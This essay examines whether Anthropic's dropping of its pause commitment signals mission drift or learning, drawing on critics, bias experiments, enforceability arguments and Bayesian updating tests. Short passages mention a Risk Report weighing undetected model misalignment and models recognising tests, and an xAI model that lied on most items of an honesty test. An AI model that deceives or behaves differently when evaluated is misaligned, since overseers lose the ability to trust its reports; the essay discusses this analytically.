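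Samin deserves credit for writing before the event. He asked Anthropic's staff whether their leaders would be able to justify dropping promises when they really needed to, and about three months later Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Other critics said afterwards that they had always known the policy was empty, which is harder to check. But Samin's foresight is only weak evidence for drift over learning, because people who expected either one had reason to predict the change. Karnofsky, who thought the pledge was badly designed, had been pushing for a rewrite for about nine months when Samin published.

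### Leaders who say the danger is real

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the labs' leaders acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building such machines by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) does not claim to know whether that choice is moral, but he argues that anyone who makes it takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He finds that Anthropic's conduct does not make sense by this standard.

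One would expect an executive who sincerely believes that competition is forcing her company to take risks with everyone's lives to put substantial effort and money into ending that competition, and to describe the danger plainly whenever someone asks. Soares complains that Amodei did not describe it plainly in a television interview in September. When Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei, by Soares's account, changed the subject to a researcher who had just resigned.

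Amodei's broader answer, as Mowshowitz reports it, is that Anthropic has always tried to start a "race to the top" by showing that companies can build AI responsibly. He says he has learned repeatedly that this works much better from the frontier. He has also proposed legislation to slow the most advanced work. If he is right about influence, building strong models is partly a way of changing the circumstances, and Soares's test becomes hard to apply. An outsider would have to know how much influence the company gains with each advance, and whether it ever uses that influence for something that would make it lose its lead.

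Soares also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which a coalition published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them.

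The word "quietly" fits the unlisted widening of the escape clause in 2024, but not the end of the pause commitment, which Anthropic announced and defended at length. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also founders of other AI companies, who have commercial interests of their own. Few of the signatories have seen Anthropic from the inside. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had sought to make safety "something on which AI companies compete".

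### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic when he announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (PBS, 2026) reports that he accused the two companies of focusing on beating each other. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

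Coxon gave up money to say so, because Anthropic's staff receive their first shares after six months and he left after four. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He kept his shares in OpenAI, a competitor, though he criticised that company too.

His testimony is well known but limited. In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip oversight steps. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people inside the company justify pushing ahead.

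That last observation is the most useful for judging drift. Anthropic's case for dropping the pause depended on rivals being close behind and more dangerous if they took the lead. If people at the company habitually exaggerate both how close rivals are and how dangerous they would be, they can reason soundly and still reach the wrong conclusion. But Coxon had been there for only four months, and he was describing a mood. To test his claim, someone would have to compare Anthropic's internal forecasts about its rivals with what those rivals later did.

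According to Soares, Amodei told Cooper that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic, and Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut.

### How a company can drift without bad faith

Ordinary features of a growing business can move a company away from its purpose even if everyone in it remains sincere, so none of these critics needs to prove that anyone at Anthropic lied.

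Money is the most obvious pressure. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, before it fell closer to $1 trillion. A long pause would threaten much of that value, and the people who decide whether to pause own some of it. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and one reader of his defence of version 3.0 was astonished that people could discuss it at such length without mentioning his financial interest.

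Investors can also influence a company without giving orders. In a memo quoted by Samin, Dario Amodei discussed seeking money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that the implicit promise of investing in later rounds could give backers "some soft power" and make their wishes harder to resist. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to hold firm if investors asked for them. Amodei saw the pressure clearly, but holding firm may be difficult, since a company that has built its plans around the next round of funding has more to lose by refusing than it did before.

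Growth changes who makes the decisions, and Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, writes that Amodei was reportedly worried that new hires had not come for the mission, a milder concern than the headline suggests. If so, the company's leaders had at least noticed the problem.

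Departures can have the same effect as hiring. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, 80 of whom would object to dropping a safety rule. Over a year 20 people leave, and because the lab is becoming more commercial, 18 of them are objectors. The lab then hires 120 people, of whom 40 would object. It now has 200 employees and 102 objectors, so the share who object has fallen from 80 per cent to 51 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A leader who polls the staff before dropping the rule will find a much smaller share opposed than a year earlier, and may sincerely conclude that the arguments for dropping it have improved.

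The people who leave may be right to go, and sometimes leaving is the only way to make the public listen. But each departure removes someone who would have argued inside the company. Shares that vest over time give doubters a reason to stay, but may also give them a reason to keep quiet.

Small exceptions can also become the norm. In her study of the Challenger disaster, Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers saw damage to the shuttle's seals that the design did not allow for, but the shuttle returned safely, so they began to treat that amount of damage as acceptable. They then judged the next flight against the last one rather than the original design.

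One can read the history of Anthropic's escape clause the same way. Once the company had widened the clause to cover careless rivals, dropping the pause commitment looked like a smaller step than it would have in 2023. But people also learn in small steps, so a series of sensible corrections would look much the same. Drift differs from correction in whether Anthropic had new evidence for each step or relied on the precedent set by the last one.

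### Experiments on judging one's own case

Psychologists and economists have studied how a stake in the outcome affects people who are trying to be fair. In one well-known experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. The researchers assigned one person to each side and gave both the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. Each knew that the other had the same information. A judge had read the same pages and decided how much, if anything, to award.

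Before negotiating, the participants guessed the judge's award and said what settlement they thought was fair. People playing the motorcyclist tended to give higher figures than people playing the driver, and the further apart a pair's figures were, the harder it was for them to settle. The researchers told some participants which side they were on before they read the testimony and told others only afterwards. Those who found out afterwards showed much less bias and settled more often.

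*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. Someone who already knows that she represents the motorcyclist notices the driver's mistakes as she reads and gives them more weight. If she learns her role after reading, she has already formed a view of the case. A lab's executives know which company they run before they see the first test result. They can be careful and honest and still be in the same position as the participants who knew their roles before reading, who did worse.

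More information may not solve the problem. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate a labour dispute in which they faced a costly strike until they agreed. The negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and the size of this bias strongly predicted how long the strikes lasted. In a further experiment, background information about the dispute made the bias worse. That is discouraging for AI safety, where the evidence is plentiful and ambiguous. The same experiment gave some reason for hope, since the bias was greatest before bargaining began.

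People can make self-serving judgments without a direct financial stake. Stark and Milyavsky note earlier findings that lawyers and law students judge fairness in a self-serving way when they represent someone else. An Anthropic employee who owns no shares may therefore still judge the evidence as the company's advocate.

Babcock and Loewenstein also review a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. This study is closer to the labs' situation because both sides could choose whom to compare themselves with, and each tended to choose districts that favoured its own case. An AI company can likewise make almost any policy look responsible by comparing itself with the most careless competitor, while a critic who compares it with its founding promises will see decline.

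These studies concern disputes over money, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally large when a lab decides whether a model is safe. They also apply to critics, since a campaigner who has said for years that the labs would break their word has a reputation to protect and may read the next policy change as selectively as any executive. The experiments support asking for neutral judges, but they cannot show which side is wrong about version 3.0.

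### What other organisations can teach about drift

Management scholars have studied this problem in charities, banks and businesses with social aims. Grimes (2019) calls it "a lazy and often false assumption" that a company moving in a new direction must be damaging itself, and argues that mission drift can be good or bad. But he was writing for investors, and the labs' critics fear changes that please investors. One of his examples fits the critics' case better. Before the financial crisis, big banks published mission statements about integrity and trust but took dangerous risks. Someone who tracked only the wording of those statements would have missed the drift.

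*Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, presents a more precise, academic version of his argument. It examines actions that conflict with an organisation's identity (what its members take it to be) or its image (what outsiders take it to be). According to a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School (2019), these actions lead to different perceptions of drift, each with its own liabilities. An organisation can respond with what the researchers call mission work, which may change how people see the inconsistency.

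The distinction between identity and image fits the RSP dispute well. Karnofsky saw the policy as a first version that might change beyond recognition, so dropping the pause was consistent with Anthropic as he understood it. Habryka had heard from employees that the policy was binding, so he saw the same act as contradicting what the company was. Both can be describing their own understanding accurately. The theory helps less in deciding which of them is right about the company's purpose. If Anthropic explained the rewrite well enough, fewer people would perceive drift, but the explanation wouldn't change its aims.

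Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) object in *Anchors Aweigh?* that this approach assumes a mission is a single guiding purpose. They argue that scholars need a better theory of missions before they can develop a theory of drift. The objection applies to Anthropic, which wants to do safety research on frontier models, raise standards across the industry and succeed commercially. In 2021 these aims seemed to support one another. If they now conflict, the company can give one more weight without abandoning the others, and its founding documents may not settle which should come first.

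Microfinance researchers have tried to avoid such arguments by measuring what lenders do. These lenders exist to make small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away. Richer customers borrow more and cost less to serve per dollar lent, so a lender under financial pressure has a reason to move towards them. Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm therefore used average loan size to look for drift. They found no general rise across the industry, despite widespread worry that lenders were abandoning the poor.

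Average loan size is an imperfect measure of mission drift, because it can grow when a lender leaves its poor customers behind or when those customers prosper and need more capital. But anyone can track it from year to year, whatever the lender says about its values, and it can provide evidence against drift as well as for it. For an AI lab, the closest equivalents might be the share of computing power it gives to safety research, or the time it allows outside testers before a release. A fall in either could have an innocent cause, such as more efficient research or better testing tools, but the lab would have to explain a measured change, which is harder than explaining its intentions.

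## The case that motive matters less than enforceability

Some observers think it is mostly pointless to argue about why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Some of them say a company that can rewrite its promise whenever it likes never made a commitment, so a rewrite needs little explanation. Others say people should ask whether the new policy is better than the old one, regardless of who benefits. The two groups often disagree about Anthropic, but neither argument depends on the motives of the company's leaders.

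### Promises that a company can rewrite

In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka told Hubinger that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. In his example, a user asks whether Habryka's website might share private messages, and Habryka points to the privacy policy, which says it never will. A week later, he uses a clause that lets him amend the policy and sends the messages to strangers. The user would have every reason to feel cheated, even though Habryka had described the policy accurately.

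Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reaches a similar verdict through political theory. He uses a three-part definition of accountability: outsiders can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. He rates the labs' voluntary commitments as failing because no outside body can penalise a lab for breaking them. He rates US medical device regulation as strong because the regulator can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. These are one analyst's ratings, but on this view the sincerity of a lab's leaders would not improve its rating.

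Karnofsky rejects the claim that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time, pointing out that the rewrite took him about a year. That effort was part of the override cost, meaning the loss of money or reputation, or the legal exposure, that a company incurs by setting aside its own commitment. Anthropic also lost trust, so it goes too far to say that the old policy committed the company to nothing. But most of the difficulty arose inside Anthropic, where outsiders had no control over it, and Karnofsky would like the process to be somewhat easier next time.

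Breaking a pledge may also have legal consequences. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's commentary, argues that the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken AI pledge as a deceptive claim. The commission looks at the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so a qualification in the small print may not protect the company. It has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies, most of which ended in settlements, so Habryka's imaginary website could well face legal action. A lab that openly withdraws a pledge before breaking it would probably be harder to pursue.

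### Hermle and Leicht's forecast

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made the enforceability argument in July 2024, well before Anthropic's rewrite, when they predicted that scaling policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that frontier models cost so much to train that a lab depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not pay for a model that might never go on sale. Even a lab that starts out caring mainly about safety must therefore behave like any other profit-seeking company to stay at the frontier, however sincere its leaders are. Hermle and Leicht added that Meta had published no such policy at the time and did not seem to have suffered for it.

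Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares this forecast with what four companies did next. Anthropic fits it best, having dropped its pause commitment 19 months later. The other three kept their rules and read them generously:

- xAI wrote in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding.
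- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.
- Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. That same month it released a version of its Deep Think mode that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. It first pointed to the evaluations of the older model, then said it had carried out additional ones.

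Hermle and Leicht were right about the pressure, but only partly right about its result. A company that interprets its own rules rarely has to discard them. Making the policies harder to amend would not have affected these three cases, because none of them involved an amendment.

The forecast's "easily" was also too strong, because Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 safeguards even though they are inconvenient. Karnofsky describes customers complaining when the classifiers block them by mistake, and others asking for exemptions. Like Samin's warning, the forecast does not help distinguish learning from drift, since a badly designed rule becomes inconvenient too. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. He differs from Hermle and Leicht mainly in thinking the policies are useful even without such a pause.

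They do deserve credit for committing themselves in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said after the rewrite that he had been right to call the policy empty. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes his remark along with a reader who asked where he had said so before the rewrite.

Hermle and Leicht also warned against turning the companies' policies into law, because legislators would then start from an outline that the companies had chosen. Wildeford is more hopeful in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Early airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily through their industry associations, and regulators later built formal rules on them. Kaplan told Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, that Anthropic had similarly wanted its commitments to lead to a treaty or legislation. Lawmakers have built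 on the companies' frameworks, but Gallagher finds that the resulting laws leave the substance and the checking largely to the companies.

### What companies did with their promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to protect model weights and to label AI-generated images. The government set no penalties for breaking the commitments and created no way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) was the first comprehensive study of what the companies had done.

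The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each. Two of them scored every item separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was a little over half, though versions of the paper give figures between 52 and 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for that area as 17 per cent, but the detailed results in one version give 23 per cent; the lower figure fits the individual scores better. The next weakest area was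 rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34 per cent.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the promises had changed the companies' conduct.

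The study partly supports the enforceability argument, because more than a year after the companies made their promises, careful researchers often could not tell whether the companies had kept them. But the companies' scores differed by as much as 70 percentage points even though none of them faced penalties, so something other than enforcement must explain the gap. The earliest signatories did best, and the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the way those companies already worked. Larger budgets for publishing documents or leaders who cared more might also explain some of the gap. Predicting which company will keep its next unenforced promise therefore requires knowing about the company as well as the promise.

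### Judging a revision on its merits

Karnofsky wants people to ask whether a change is good, without strongly presuming that loosening a promise is either wrong or fine. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but not hard to change policies in general.

A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but is no evidence that the claim is false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people believe that smoke alarms save lives, and that belief is true. Likewise, when Anthropic argues that pausing alone would hand the lead to more careless companies, pointing to its share price does not answer the argument. A critic has to show that one of the premises is wrong, perhaps because rivals are further behind than Anthropic thinks.

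Looking at the merits can also reveal things an argument about motives would miss. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It can now settle for weaker safeguards by doing nothing, whereas before it had to act and explain itself first. A reader can see this drawback without any theory of why Anthropic made the change.

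Outsiders can sometimes judge whether a promise is realistic before the company revises it. Habryka, who describes his background in computer security as amateur, says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the company could not keep its commitment to protect its models from state-backed hackers and would end up changing it. He says nearly all of them dismissed the warning. He also recalls telling people who wanted America to beat China that China would steal any powerful model. Some replied that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. If he remembers these conversations correctly, an unrealistic promise misled people about strategy, and it would have done so even if Anthropic made it sincerely.

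More often, outsiders lack the evidence. Karnofsky declines to name the companies he thinks would exploit a rival's pause, so readers cannot check one of the main premises for dropping the commitment. In version 3.0, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without giving a reason. Williams and Freund could only guess that the company now thinks these are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

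If an argument sets out all its premises and readers can check them, it doesn't matter who wrote it. An author's interests matter much more when readers have to take a premise on trust, because they then need to know whether the author is reliable and what the author stands to gain. A company with a stake in the conclusion also chooses which arguments to develop. It can pay talented people to look for reasons to keep building, and every reason they publish may be correct, while nobody with the same access looks for reasons to stop. The sensible response is to keep taking the published reasons seriously and to ask what is missing from the case.

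### How much the company is left to decide

Version 3.0 leaves Anthropic wide discretion, so its merits depend partly on how the company's staff will use that discretion. Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in the text forces the Risk Reports or the Roadmap to be good. He says policies like this work mostly through people inside the company who take them seriously.

Two labs could adopt identical policies requiring a risk report every six months. One might give the job to its most sceptical researchers and publish findings that embarrass it, while the other gives it to the communications team. Outsiders can compare the results after a few reports, but until then they can only go by what they know of each lab's leaders, staff and incentives. Someone trying to judge such a policy only on its merits therefore ends up judging motives too.

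Making the policy enforceable would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. OpenAI's dispute was over what a rule meant, and a court would have had to interpret the same words. Companies can also choose what binds them. Gallagher reports that shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with it that sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the framework is so easy to satisfy. Better-written rules would help but still leave gaps. For example, a law can require a company to test for a dangerous ability, but it can't easily specify how hard testers must try to find it.

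The need to judge a lab's motives depends on how much the lab will still be free to decide. A legislator considering whether to make a safeguard compulsory can largely ignore motives, because the law will apply to every developer, including careless ones, and today's leaders may be gone by the time it matters. Lawmakers who leave a pledge voluntary because Anthropic's leaders seem sincere are assuming that whoever runs the company in several years will be sincere too. A regulator can decide whether a company broke a clear rule without asking why, and a researcher with access to the data can decide whether a new test works better than the old one. A business customer can write the safeguards it needs into a contract.

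A researcher thinking of joining a lab can't avoid the question of motive, because she will spend years working under policies that nobody has written yet. An official who has to accept a lab's private assurance about evidence it won't share is in much the same position. Both are trusting people to make choices that no rule covers, so they need some idea of what those people want and how they behave when caution means giving something up. Someone reading a Risk Report can check its reasoning without knowing this, but needs to know it to decide how far to believe the results that Anthropic has kept private.

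## Does the lab change its mind the way evidence would require?

Outsiders usually judge a lab's motives from clues, such as a deleted rule or a missing announcement. They can use probability theory to decide how much weight to give each clue, and to check whether someone's beliefs have changed as an honest person's would. These methods don't require knowing what anyone at the lab was thinking, but they do require numbers, which labs seldom publish.

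### What one clue is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clue favours drift over learning. It is the chance of seeing the clue if the lab has drifted, divided by the chance of seeing it if the lab has learned. A ratio of 2 means the clue is twice as likely under drift. If the ratio is 1, the clue is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for either, however bad it looks.

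An observer states her opinion as odds and multiplies them by the ratio. If she thinks drift and learning are equally likely, her odds of drift start at 1 to 1. A clue with a ratio of 2 raises them to 2 to 1, a 67 per cent probability of drift. This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses it to study biased reasoning.

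Consider an invented example. A lab weakens a safety rule and does not announce the change. An observer who starts with even odds then finds that the lab had published its reason a year earlier. She makes these guesses:

| Clue | Chance if the lab has drifted | Chance if the lab has learned | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It weakened the rule | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| It did not announce the change | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
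| It had published the reason a year earlier | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The three ratios multiply to 1.2, giving odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of drift, or a probability of about 55 per cent, so she ends up almost as undecided as she began. The weakening alone would have raised the probability only to 60 per cent, because she thinks a lab that learns from experience will often loosen something too.

Her answer depends on her guesses. If she thought that labs that learn weaken their rules only 30 per cent of the time, the same clues would bring her estimate of drift to 71 per cent. If she had started at 25 per cent, she would finish at 29, and if she had started at 75, she would finish at 78. Two people can therefore agree about every clue and still disagree about the lab because they started with different estimates.

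Different facts would also change the observer's estimate. If the lab had not published its reason in advance, that clue would have a ratio of 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5) and her estimate would reach 83 per cent. If the lab had published the reason and also announced the change, her estimate would fall to 26 per cent. Checking the date of one document can therefore affect her estimate more than the weakening that started the argument.

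In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most public evidence about the labs is weak and arrives almost daily, so a regular reader of AI news could become very confident without having learned much.

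### Clues that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each clue adds something new. Suppose the observer also notices that the lab's changelog omits the weakened rule. On its own, this might justify a ratio of 2. But a lab that tells nobody about a change will also leave it out of the changelog, and she has already counted the silence. If she multiplied by 2 again, she would be counting the same fact twice and would put the probability of drift at 71 per cent.

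To avoid this, she has to ask how likely each clue is given the ones she has already counted, which can change her conclusion. Suppose a lab that has published its reason in advance normally announces the change too, and fails to do so only through an oversight that is equally common under drift and learning. The silence then has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio falls to 0.6, so the probability of drift is about 38 per cent and the same three clues now favour learning.

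Labs face the same problem when they assess their own models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* considers whether its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, meaning harmful aims that affect their behaviour generally. The report calls this "very unlikely". In two of the four supporting claims, it uses "unlikely", and in the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Several mildly reassuring findings can justify a strongly reassuring conclusion if they are independent. But one limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, several of the findings could be wrong for the same reason.

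Anthropic removed several commitments from its policy and added several new ones in a single rewrite, version 3.0. Critics who treat each removal as a separate sign of drift are counting one decision many times, as are defenders who treat each addition as a separate sign of good faith. Even a long run of weakenings, like the one Zhu found, may come from a handful of decisions.

### Surprises that always point the same way

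In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how courts reasoned about them. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, reasoning that witches try to appear virtuous. They took both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses Spee's account to introduce a rule the courts broke. An observation can make guilt more likely only if its absence would have made guilt less likely.

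The beliefs a rational person might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average out to the belief she holds now. The observer in the invented example can check this before she looks for an earlier statement of the lab's reason. Considering only that clue, she puts the chance of drift at 50 per cent. Her guesses give her a 35 per cent chance of finding the statement, which would lower her estimate to about 29 per cent, and a 65 per cent chance of not finding it, which would raise her estimate to about 62 per cent. The weighted average of the two results is 50 per cent.

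A rational forecaster can predict which way her belief will probably move, but she cannot expect it to move that way on average. If she did, she should have changed her belief already. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99 per cent sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She will almost certainly become one percentage point more confident, but there is a 1 per cent chance that her confidence will drop by 99 points, so her expected change is zero.

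The rule also means, as Carlsmith points out, that a person should never think it more than 50 per cent likely that her probability for something will double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will grow tenfold. Suppose a lab's leaders publicly put the chance that they will have to abandon a safety rule at 5 per cent, but feel fairly sure that they will put it at 50 per cent once their models improve. Their 5 per cent is too low, and they are giving the public more assurance than they have themselves.

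In November 2026 Anthropic acted much as this rule recommends. Its policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and Anthropic had said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it now judged the threshold met, without waiting for a current model to meet it. It based this judgment "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

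The announcement is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives. Admitting that a danger threshold has been reached invites scrutiny, which a company that had drifted might want to avoid. But investors can also infer from this threshold that the company's research is speeding up, which such a company might want them to know. The likelihood ratio could therefore be close to 1.

Yudkowsky has applied his rule to the dispute over Anthropic's policy. In a remark quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, he asks people to update and "not always be surprised in the same direction" when his cynicism proves right. He also asks them to count only outcomes, not promises a company has yet to keep. This is reasonable as long as they count good outcomes too, such as the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic has kept in force. A critic who calls a dropped pause commitment greed, but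 would have called a kept one marketing, is treating either outcome as proof of guilt, as Spee's judges did.

The rule applies to beliefs, though, not policies. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he never saw a substantial voluntary pause as a core goal of such policies. If so, his opinion of unilateral pauses may hardly have changed between 2023 and 2026, while Anthropic's policy on them changed a lot. He does report one change of mind, that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. Testing whether that change was rational would require knowing how hard he thought they were in 2023 and what he learned afterwards.

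### Measuring how far beliefs move

Augenblick and Rabin turned the same principle into a test that an outsider can run using only a person's stated probabilities over time, without knowing what evidence the person saw.

The test compares movement with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, so one big jump counts for more than several small steps of the same total size. Uncertainty at any moment is the probability multiplied by its complement, p(1-p), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent, 0.09 at 10 or 90 per cent, and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. She can change her mind a great deal, provided that she tends to become surer.

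Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the chance that both land heads. The chance starts at 25 per cent, where the uncertainty is 0.1875. Half the time, the first toss lands tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement is 0.0625. Otherwise, the chance rises to 50 per cent and the second toss moves it to zero or 100 per cent, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average of 0.0625 and 0.3125 is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty at the start.

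Suppose a lab estimates every six months how likely it is to meet its next security standard without pausing, and its estimates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Each of the four changes is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, so the total movement is 0.16. The uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is zero. The lab ends up as confident in the opposite answer as it was in its original one.

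The rise from 10 to 90 per cent in the estimated probability that the lab would fail looks suspicious but proves little. By Carlsmith's limit, a rational forecaster has up to a one in nine chance of making this ninefold increase. If nine honest labs each tracked one such question, one rise this large would not be surprising.

Augenblick and Rabin's formal cutoffs are even more lenient. For a series that starts at 10 or 90 per cent and continues until the answer is clear, they would reject rationality at the usual 5 per cent level only if the movement exceeded 1.64. Even if the lab met its standard after all, the last jump from 10 to 100 per cent would bring its total to just 0.97. For their stronger test, which pools many series, they suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take 19 series like the lab's without that last jump.

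A lab can fail the test without any commercial motive. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people who had forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved about 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The organisers had paid them to take part, regardless of accuracy. Those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. One should therefore compare a lab with ordinary forecasters before an ideal one.

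The test is also poorly suited to detecting the drift that critics allege. It detects beliefs that keep returning towards 50 per cent, but it can't detect errors in a change that starts there. If the invented series had begun at 0.5 and fallen to 0.3 and then 0.1, its movement would have been 0.08 and its reduction in uncertainty 0.16, so the lab would have looked too steady.

A simpler test works better for detecting a steady slide in one direction: average all the changes and check whether the result is close to zero. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 60 per cent when they should have started at 50. With 100 series, their own test detected the error 6 per cent of the time, while the simple average detected it 52 per cent of the time. They note that looking for a bias towards one answer requires some idea of which answer people would favour. This is easy to guess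 for an AI lab, because the convenient answer is usually the one that lets it train or release the next model.

Researchers already run tests of this kind on language models, because they can ask a model for a probability at every step, which outsiders cannot do with a lab's executives. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's starting belief predicts the direction it then moves. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies that measure, along with Augenblick and Rabin's, to AI agents.

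### Would the opposite evidence have tightened the policy?

The reversal test needs only a decision and the lab's stated reason for it. When a lab says a finding led it to loosen a rule, the test is whether the opposite finding would have led it to tighten the rule. If the lab would have loosened the rule either way, the finding was not the reason.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on a similar exercise, one about how people absorb new evidence on social issues and one about how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This matters for labs because the experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that good intentions are not enough to prevent bias.

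The exercise can also make people more moderate without making them more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes one theory in which people faced with two possibilities settle on a view between them. A safety team with strong evidence of danger should not moderate its view just because someone asked it to imagine the reverse.

Anthropic's argument about rivals does best on the reversal test. The company now promises to strengthen some safeguards if competitors strengthen theirs, so it has stated in advance how it would respond to the opposite evidence. But Anthropic still decides whether a competitor's safeguards are good enough to count, which leaves it some room to avoid strengthening its own.

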